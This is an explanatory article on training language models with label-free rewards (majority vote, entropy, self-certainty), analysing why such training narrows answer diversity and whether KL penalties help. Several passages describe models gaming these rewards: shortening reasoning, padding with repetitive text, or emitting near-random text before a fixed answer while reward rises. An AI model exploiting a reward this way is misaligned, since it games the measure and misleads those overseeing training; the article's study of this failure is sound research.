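# Preserving output diversity when a language model is trained on its own agreement or confidence

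## How can a model be trained on its own agreement or confidence, and what does diversity mean here?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next token from those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The training program samples responses, called rollouts, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely.

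For a mathematics problem, the reward usually comes from a label, the known correct answer. A rollout that ends in the right number earns 1 and any other rollout earns 0. Label-free training still rewards rollouts, but it computes the reward from the model's own outputs, using either how well a rollout agrees with the others or how confident the model was in producing it. Neither quantity measures correctness directly, so the method relies on the assumption, stated in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. The first experiments produced gains, but *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that these early gains later give way to collapse.

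Models are trained on their own agreement or confidence mostly because labels are scarce. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, argue that large-scale annotation becomes impractical as tasks grow harder and more numerous. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that new or specialised domains may lack both labels and reliable automatic checkers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, consider future models whose work humans can no longer easily evaluate.

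### One update on eight rollouts

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and compares each rollout with its own group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

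In a made-up problem, the correct answer is 36. Of eight rollouts, five end in 42, two in 36 and one in 7. The training program has no label, so it uses the most common answer, 42, as a pseudo-label, which it treats as correct. Each rollout ending in 42 gets a majority reward of 1, and the others get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority reward | Advantage | Advantage if the label 36 set the reward |
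|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 36 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the update makes the text of the five "42" rollouts more likely and the text of the other three less likely, even though two of those three were right. If 42 had been the correct answer, the majority reward would have been the same as the labelled reward.

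Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on problems where the group's rewards vary little, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If seven of the eight rollouts ended in 42, the eighth would get an advantage of −2.65, about twice the −1.29 in the table. If all eight ended in 42, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero.

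### The majority reward and the confidence rewards

The method of Zuo and colleagues, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on the very questions that will later test it, without their answers. For each question the program samples 64 rollouts, extracts the final answers, takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, and then trains on 32 of the 64. The reward is the one in the example:

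r = 1 if the rollout's answer equals the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

The "majority" answer here is the most common one, which can be less than half of all answers. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the most common answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before this training made up only 16.6% of its answers.

Even such thin majorities can give mostly correct rewards. Zuo and colleagues found that the pseudo-label was right only 37% of the time at the start of training on AIME 2024, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that true labels would have given, because the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose two of eight rollouts end in the same wrong number and the other six end in six different wrong numbers. The majority reward is then wrong for two rollouts and correct for six. In the table above, where the wrong answers cluster on 42, it is wrong for seven of eight. But a high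 match rate can still come with a poor training signal. In the scattered case, the six correct zeros give no information about the right answer, and the only positive advantage still goes to a wrong one.

A graded version of the reward uses the size of each faction. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sort a group's responses into clusters with the same meaning and pay each response the share of the group in its cluster:

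r = (rollouts in the same cluster) / (rollouts in the group)

In the example, the rewards become 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and the advantages become +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, so training penalizes the runner-up answer less than the rare one. Clustering answers by meaning also allows the idea to be applied to free-form answers, not just numbers.

Confidence rewards need no final answer to compare, which makes them usable for tasks such as writing code. They come straight from the token probabilities. Write pₜ for the model's distribution over the next token at step t. Its entropy,

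H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

where v runs over the vocabulary, is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The method of Agarwal and colleagues, EM-RL, rewards a rollout with the negative of this entropy, summed over its tokens:

r = −Σₜ H(pₜ)

He and colleagues list another method, RENT, under the same formula, with the sum averaged over the length of the response. EM-RL also has a sequence version, r = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ), where yₜ is the token the model sampled; this is the log-probability of the whole response. Agarwal and colleagues expect the token version to favour near-determinism at every step, and so concentrate probability on fewer reasoning paths, while they expect the sequence version to favour probable responses whether or not the paths are few. EM-RL subtracts a baseline known as RLOO, the average reward of the other rollouts for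 the same prompt, instead of using GRPO's normalisation.

Zhao and colleagues named their method Intuitor. Its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's distribution lies from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability:

r = (1/n) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(nV)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the vocabulary size, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39 and a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Both rewards are higher for the second distribution. Zhao and colleagues preferred self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy.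 Intuitor replaces the usual reward in GRPO with self-certainty and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

Practitioners can add further terms to any of these rewards. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy diverges from a reference model, usually a copy from before training, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. An entropy bonus raises the reward when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens or answers. Clipping cuts off the ratio of a token's new to old probability at 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for some small ε, which limits what one update can gain by changing that probability.

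### The gains of 2025

In TTRL's original experiments, the accuracy of a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on the AMC competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average over the four rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose less, from 26.8% to 35.0%. Zuo and colleagues also trained a model on MATH-500 with the true answers, and TTRL's accuracy curve came close to that run's. More surprisingly, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained with TTRL on AMC ended more than 20 points above its own initial majority vote, so the method did more than teach the model to give its initial majority answer every time.

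Some of this gain probably has little to do with mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on the easiest level and 36.3% on the middle one, a gap that difficulty cannot explain. Its average response length ranged across levels from about 1,750 to 2,340 tokens, under a limit of 3,072. After training, the range was about 610 to 990. A model that learns to stop and state its answer will score higher even if its reasoning is no better.

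The confidence rewards did about as well on the same family of models. EM-RL's token version raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 42.1% for GRPO and 43.9% for RLOO, both using labels. Agarwal and colleagues stopped every run early, using a validation set, so these figures don't show how the method performs in longer training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 40.6% to 41.0%, while RLOO with labels reached 52.0%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the Llama model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness in mathematics.

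Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. GRPO raised it to 63.6%, both with labels and with majority pseudo-labels. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark outside the training data, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with labels lowered it slightly to 8.5%.

### What counts as diversity

Accuracy on a single response does not measure how varied a model's responses are, and papers use "diversity" for several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

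Token entropy is the H(pₜ) defined above, averaged over the steps of many responses. It measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Answer diversity depends only on the final answers. One can measure it by counting the distinct answers (three in the example of eight rollouts) or by computing the entropy of the answer frequencies, which also reflects how uneven they are. For frequencies of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, the answer entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all eight rollouts agreed and 2.08 if all eight differed.

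*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured token entropy and answer entropy in models trained with labels. In ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both can happen at once because a model may spread probability over many phrasings at each step and still reach the same answer. High token entropy is therefore not evidence that a model's answers are varied.

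A narrower set of answers isn't always a loss either. If a problem has one correct answer, a perfect model gives only that one, and accuracy rose in both of these models. Narrowing is a concern on problems that the model gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses per question by final answer and found that answer entropy dropped after training with labels, even on questions that the base model almost never solved, where the responses often cluster around a wrong answer.

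Reasoning diversity is variety in the solution paths. Five rollouts that end in 42 may contain five different arguments or one argument in five wordings, and the answer entropy is the same either way. Reasoning diversity is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because measuring it requires deciding which differences in the text count as a different method.

Pass@k brings correctness back in. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, and pass@1 is the ordinary accuracy of one response. If a single response to a given problem is correct with probability p, then k independent responses all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

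pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the results over its problems, and it depends on how the successes are distributed across them. For example, on a set of ten problems, model A might have a 30% chance of solving each one, while model B always solves three and never solves the other seven.

| | Chance of success per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
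|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 on all ten | 30% | 99.7% |
| Model B | 1 on three, 0 on seven | 30% | 30% |

Model A and Model B score the same when each gets one attempt per problem. With sixteen attempts, Model A solves nearly every problem, while Model B solves no more than it did with one.

In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting an estimate of p into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The remedy is to sample n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k responses drawn from the n without replacement include at least one correct one. With one success in four samples, the plain formula gives a pass@2 of 44%, and the corrected estimate is 50%.

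Real models show milder versions of the contrast between A and B. On a task of counting animals' legs, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved 28% of the questions in one attempt, while the model it was trained from solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training had not reduced coverage there.

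Computing pass@k requires labels, so during label-free training Zuo and colleagues instead track the entropy of the model's outputs and the majority ratio, the share of rollouts that give the most common answer. In the example of eight rollouts, the majority ratio is 5/8, and it would still be 5/8 if 42 were correct.

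## Why do these rewards narrow what the model produces?

A majority reward makes the most common answer more common. That answer is then more likely to win the next vote and earn the reward again, and the other answers lose probability each time. This concentration is called sharpening. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the exact average behaviour in the smallest case, which has one problem, two possible answers and three rollouts per update.

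### One problem, two answers, three rollouts

Call the answers A and B, and let p be the probability that a rollout ends in A. Training acts on the logit, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and grows without limit as p approaches 1. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, a rewarded rollout contributes a push of 1 − p if it ends in A and −p if it ends in B. Averaging over all the ways the three rollouts could fall gives

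average push on z = p(1 − p) × [P(A wins the vote, if one rollout ends in A) − P(B wins the vote, if one rollout ends in B)]

If one rollout ends in A, then A loses only when both of the others end in B, so A wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)². By the same reasoning, B wins with probability 1 − p² if one rollout ends in B. The difference is p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1, so

average push on z = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

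The factor 2p − 1 sets the direction of the push, which favours whichever answer is already more likely. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks the push as the model approaches certainty. At p = 0.60 the push is 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048. With a step size of 10, chosen to keep the example short, the first update adds 0.48 to the logit and raises p to about 0.71.

| Updates so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average push on z |
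|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.054 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct. If A is correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 93% in three updates. If B is correct, the same three updates cut accuracy from 40% to 7%, and pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to about two thirds. With more updates, the model almost never produces B.

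These figures are averages, and individual runs vary because the rollouts are sampled. At p = 0.60, B still wins 35% of three-rollout votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of error. A sample can miss the model's true majority, which becomes rarer as the number of rollouts grows, or the true majority can itself be wrong, which more rollouts can't correct. If the correct answer has probability 0.40, the pseudo-label is wrong in 65% of votes with three rollouts and in about 95% with 63, and the average push towards the wrong answer grows from 0.048 to about 0.21.

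GRPO follows the same curve. Ding found that with three rollouts, its average push is √2 times the formula above, so it sharpens faster. The push comes only from groups with split votes, though, because unanimous groups have zero advantage under GRPO. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that as agreement grows, the advantages of rollouts that match the majority answer shrink towards zero, while the penalty on those that differ keeps increasing. A single differing rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 in a group of eight and −5.57 in a group of 32. A correct answer that has become rare is therefore penalized most heavily on the few occasions when it appears.

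When rollouts give more than two different answers, a wrong answer is rewarded if it is the most common, even without a majority. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the feedback as a race between the leading answers. In an example from *TRUER* (2026), 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. If the wrong majority were detected and its reward withheld, all 32 rewards would be 0 and the group would produce no update. This would stop the damage but would not teach the model the right answer.

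### Where repeated updates lead

He and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for the majority reward. They begin with a standard result about rewards combined with a KL penalty. If the penalty has coefficient β and measures divergence from some starting policy, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Responses with the majority answer have r = 1 and all others have r = 0, so one full update gives

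new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

At a probability of 0.60 the odds are 1.5. With β = 1, the first update raises the probability to 0.80, the second to 0.92 and the third to 0.97.

The theorem assumes here that each update starts from the current policy, so the multiplication repeats without limit. If every update were instead measured from the same fixed reference model, the odds would be multiplied only once, and the probability would stop at 0.80.

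The theorem also requires that the majority answer stay the same throughout training and that every update cover at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the best policy. The probability of the initial majority answer then converges to 1, and the remaining probability eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. That factor is e^(−1/β) only if each update reaches the best policy exactly. Real updates go only part of the way, so they converge more slowly.

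He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per update. On every problem, the same answer led throughout, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% by step 50. However, their ordinary training runs use 8 rollouts. An answer with a 7% share will often lose a vote among eight, so the stable-majority assumption is much less secure there. *PowerFlow* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, proving that training on the expected majority reward converges to the initially most probable answer, provided there is only one such answer. That proof also describes average behaviour and leaves out the randomness of sampled votes.

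The theorem implies that, in the limit, the majority reward eliminates diversity in answers but preserves diversity in the reasoning that leads to the majority answer. Responses with any other answer have probability zero, while responses with the majority answer keep their original proportions. For example, if the model originally reached that answer by algebra twice as often as by geometry, it would still do so. Actual training may not preserve these proportions, because it uses only a few sampled responses and changes parameters that all responses share.

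Confidence rewards don't have this property even in theory. One such reward averages log pₜ(yₜ) over a response's n tokens. He and colleagues show that, under this reward, one full update from the current policy multiplies a response's probability by that probability raised to the power 1/(βn). If two equally long solutions end in the same answer, each update raises the more likely one's probability relative to the other's. He and colleagues only sketch a proof for the confidence rewards, and they leave out self-certainty because a response with a high self-certainty score isn't always probable.

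### What happens to individual problems

He and colleagues also measured how often such training corrects a mistake. They took 25 random problems from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with eight rollouts per update. The reward was the average log-probability just described, not the majority vote. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next token.

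Correctness changed on 3 of the 25 problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two of the three changed from wrong to right, and in both, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct even though the greedy answer was not. In the third, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong, and a correct greedy answer became a wrong one. So the initial greedy answer doesn't fully determine the outcome, which seems to depend on whether the highest-reward rollouts are correct.

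When a model trains on a whole benchmark, its average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse on some problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately during majority-vote training. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, they classed 53.8% of problems as degraded and 0.2% as learned, although single-response accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The shares were 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems reliably.

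The comparison makes the training look worse than it was, because "learned" covers only problems that the model could not solve at first and leaves out progress on problems that it sometimes solved. But the change over the course of training is close to what the two-answer formula predicts. Among the Llama model's problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of early steps and in almost none by the final third of training. Lin and colleagues found that problems rarely recovered after a wrong answer took over.

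### How the formula shapes the failure

Sharpening explains why probability concentrates, but the form of the resulting text depends on the reward's formula, because a response can raise some rewards in ways unrelated to its answer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

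| Reward | Formula tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 if the answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Gradual decline |
| Probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | Very short outputs |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/n) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/n) Σₜ H(pₜ) | Repetition |

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Each probability is at most 1, so adding a token can lower the product but never raise it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003. The model can raise its reward far more by cutting its reasoning short than by reasoning well, and its outputs became shorter as a result.

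The two entropy rewards divide by length, which removes the penalty on long responses but lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable text, such as repetition. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text, each with a log-probability of −0.01, the average rises to −0.13 although the solution is the same. Agarwal and colleagues defined their original EM-RL rewards as sums over tokens rather than averages, so padding can't raise them, because each added token contributes zero or less.

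Self-certainty is also averaged over length, yet it declined only gradually. He et al. suggest that comparing each token distribution with the uniform one sharpens the model less aggressively. In the earlier toy vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gave an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001 give an entropy of 0.62 and a self-certainty of 2.46. Unlike the entropy rewards, self-certainty favours the second distribution. A model can therefore increase its self-certainty by ruling out implausible tokens while it remains undecided between two plausible ones.

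The majority reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly reward brevity or repetition. Of the five rewards, majority and self-certainty kept the highest accuracy. Neither collapsed within one epoch, though longer runs with the majority reward did collapse.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) is an early account of such a decline. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority reward, using 32 rollouts per problem, and tested it on three sets of competition problems that were not in the training data. When the training problems came from the MATH dataset or past AIME competitions, the model's peak accuracy was about the same as with true labels.

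On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as in training with labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the labelled run kept improving slowly. At about the time accuracy dropped, the majority reward and the model's divergence from the base model both jumped. Anyone watching only the reward would have concluded that training was going well. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained on MATH for more than two epochs, so the DAPO problems were not the only cause.

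The text the model produces after the drop is an extreme case of high token entropy without varied answers. Shafayat and colleagues describe a nearly random string of tokens followed by a fixed final answer, almost regardless of the question. This can happen because rollouts that all end in the same answer receive the full reward, whatever text comes before it.

### Why training can still beat the vote it started from

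If each problem simply sharpened towards its own initial majority, the trained model could do no better than the base model's majority vote. But Zuo and colleagues saw a model beat its own initial vote, and He and colleagues made the same comparison on two models:

| Model | Base model, majority of 1,024 responses | After TTRL, single response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
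| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The base models' vote had almost stopped changing by 32 responses, so more voting would not have closed the gap. He and colleagues say they trained and tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but the benchmark in this comparison was probably AMC, because Zuo and colleagues reported the same 68.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model on AMC and 40.2% on AIME 2024. On either benchmark, some of the gain may again come from finishing responses within the length limit.

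If training does more than repeat the initial votes, training on one problem must affect the answers to others. He and colleagues found a direct sign of this when they trained the model on six problems, one at a time, choosing problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. The answers to two other problems, which were not used in the training, went from wrong to right. Those two were favourable cases, since training on either problem by itself had also corrected its answer, but they show that rewarding errors on one problem can improve the answer to another.

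Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen. An update adds up the gradients from a batch of problems and applies the total to parameters that all problems share. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own problem. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but Wilson and colleagues calculated that the batch update would raise the expected true reward on 82% of them.

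The effect of the errors depends on whether they point in the same direction. The sum of 100 equal-sized errors is 100 times as long as one error if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as long if their directions are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues measured the average cosine between the gradients of different problems, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On problems with a correct majority, gradients computed with true labels had an average cosine of 0.022, which is small but enough to build up over a large batch. The errors introduced by majority voting had an average cosine of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. The useful part of the update therefore accumulates while the errors largely cancel. On all five models tested, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the labelled one, within the margin of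 error.

Wilson and colleagues found that the effect of wrong rewards depends on which responses receive them, as well as how many do. They reversed about 20% of the true rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses and measured the cosine between the expected update and the correct direction. When they chose the reversals at random, the direction did not change, with an estimated cosine of 1.01 (sampling noise can push the estimate slightly above 1). When they reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed about 31% by the same length rule, it fell to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

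Confidence rewards do worse on this measure because they favour the same kind of text on every problem. The cosine for Intuitor's reward was 0.90, rising to 0.97 after correction for length, though the corrected version reached only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models. This is consistent with the collapses into short or repetitive text, since a bias towards such text is shared across problems and a larger batch does not average it out.

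The cancellation also helped on problems outside the training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been correct became wrong.

Even so, most of the improvement from majority-vote training was sharpening, meaning that the model learned to give in one attempt an answer it could already have found by voting. Over all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a single response rose by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points gained by training with labels. The accuracy of a 64-response vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with labels raised it to 84.5%.

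The runs were also short, at 26 steps, and used a single model. Wilson and colleagues report that entropy rose sharply after step 15 of the majority-vote run, but they did not analyse that period. They compared errors from one update to the next over nine steps, and the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect majority voting to fail where the same mistake recurs across many problems, as with a widely held misconception. The fixed answer that Shafayat and colleagues observed is an extreme case of such a mistake.

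## Does a KL penalty to the reference model stop the narrowing?

If the reference model stays fixed, a KL penalty limits how far sharpening can go. But at the coefficients researchers commonly use, the model can still become almost certain of its answers, so the penalty barely changes them.

### Where a fixed reference stops the sharpening

Take the earlier problem with two answers. The reference model gives A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.40, and A earns a reward of 1 throughout training while B earns 0. Responses with the same answer earn the same reward, so the best policy leaves their relative proportions alone. The only thing left to choose is q, the new probability of A. The quantity to maximise is

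J(q) = q − β × [q log(q / 0.60) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.40)]

The first term is the expected reward, and the bracket is the KL divergence from the reference. At the maximum the slope of J is zero, which gives

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(0.60 / 0.40) + 1/β

or, in terms of odds,

q / (1 − q) = 1.5 × e^(1/β)

In the previous section, this formula described one full update. With a fixed reference, it describes the end point of the whole run, because the penalty in every later update still measures distance from the same 0.60.

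| β | Factor e^(1/β) | Final probability of A | Final probability of B | Pass@16 if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 97% |
| 0.558 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 7% |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | almost exactly 1 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0% |

β must be about 0.56 to hold A at 0.90. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, call 0.001 a commonly used value, and He and colleagues tested 0.005 in label-free training. Both values are more than a hundred times too small to keep the model producing B.

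*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to everything the reference can produce, and concludes that the model therefore cannot collapse. The first part is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because a probability can be above zero and still be too small, such as 10⁻⁸⁷, for anyone ever to sample B.

The penalty is weak because a model can become certain of an answer without diverging far from the reference. Going from 0.60 to complete certainty about A produces a divergence of log(1/0.60), or 0.51. With β = 0.005 the penalty is 0.0026, while the expected reward rises by 0.40. The penalty also does little to slow the move towards certainty. By the time A has reached 0.99, its log-odds have risen by 4.2, so the penalty's gradient is only about 2% (0.005 × 4.2) as large as the reward's opposing gradient.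 *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and a KL term only opposes it, so the balance between them has to be tuned.

β is hard to tune because it sets the factor by which an answer's odds are multiplied, not the answer's final share. With the β that lets A rise from 0.60 to 0.90, an answer that starts at 0.17 would rise to about 0.55. Tuning is also harder when rewards take many values. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the optimum makes the one with the higher reward e^(d/β) times as likely as the other, where d is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 becomes a factor of about 10⁴³. Confidence rewards almost always differ slightly between responses, so a weak penalty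 would let trivial differences in confidence determine which response the model gives.

Small coefficients still matter for the text before the answer, because the penalty adds up over all the tokens of a response. If a model replaced 1,000 tokens of reasoning with near-random text, and each token diverged from the reference by 1 on average, the total divergence would be 1,000. At β = 0.005 the penalty would be 5, which is more than any majority reward can offset. So a weak penalty can discourage the degenerate text that Shafayat and colleagues saw late in training, while barely discouraging the narrowing of answers.

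*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) builds on this difference. The method trains on majority votes but leaves the tokens of the final answer out of both the reward update and the KL term, and the paper proves that the KL cost of degenerate reasoning grows at least in proportion to its length. This doesn't quite establish the paper's further claim that the method prevents global collapse, because the proof doesn't show that the cost exceeds the reward. A model can also concentrate on one answer to a problem while its reasoning stays ordinary.

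### When the reference moves

The KL penalty limits the narrowing only if the reference model stays fixed. If training replaces the reference with the current policy, the penalty drops to zero and the odds can grow by another factor of e^(1/β). With β = 0.558, the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.90 before any reset, to 0.98 after one reset, and to 0.997 after two. The convergence theorem of He and colleagues covers the extreme case, in which the reference is reset at every update.

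Researchers reset the reference because the limit also stops useful learning. Suppose training with labels rewards a correct answer that the reference gives only 1% of the time. With β = 0.5 and a fixed reference, the answer's probability can't rise above 7%. One reset lets it reach 36%, and a second lets it reach 80%. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs with verified answers, resets its reference from time to time because the KL term would otherwise dominate the update and stall progress.

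Without labels, resetting the reference model lets the policy move further toward whichever answer is already most likely. Accuracy keeps rising if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, the reset removes the pull toward the old reference, which was all that still protected the correct answer.

A gentler version is an exponential moving average (EMA), where the reference moves a small fraction of the way towards the policy after each update. M-GRPO, a label-free method that Huang, Xu and Li (2026) mention in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, uses a slowly moving anchor of this kind. The policy can never get more than 1/β ahead of the reference in log-odds, but the reference keeps following, so the penalty limits only how fast the policy moves. If the reference closes 1% of the gap in log-odds at each update and β is 0.558, the probability of A takes about 130 updates to rise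 from 0.90 to 0.99. That may be slow enough for a short run with a planned end, but it does not change where a long run ends up.

### What the penalty did in label-free training

He et al. tested the penalty by adding a KL term with β = 0.005 to their standard run on DAPO-17k, which uses eight rollouts per problem and no KL term. With the majority reward, the penalty brought small early gains and more variance, and it delayed collapse by about 40 steps. One pass through the data takes roughly 250 steps. Runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, so halving the number of rollouts delayed collapse about as much as the penalty did.

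The 40-step figure is a little hard to interpret, since He and colleagues also report that the run with eight rollouts and no penalty stayed stable through the whole epoch. The figure probably refers to the start of the decline, not a complete breakdown.

The KL penalty had little effect on training or benchmark scores for the confidence rewards. With the two entropy rewards, the most confident response to each problem was correct somewhat more often, but both rewards still collapsed, as did the probability reward. Only self-certainty avoided collapse with the penalty, and it is doubtful that the penalty was the reason. Self-certainty was also stable when He and colleagues varied the number of rollouts and the mini-batch size, in runs whose default settings had no KL term.

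He and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward, which changes along with the policy. They argue that regularization suits a fixed reward but cannot stabilize a system with a changing one. The reward pushes the policy towards certainty, the KL term pulls it back, and training oscillates between the two.

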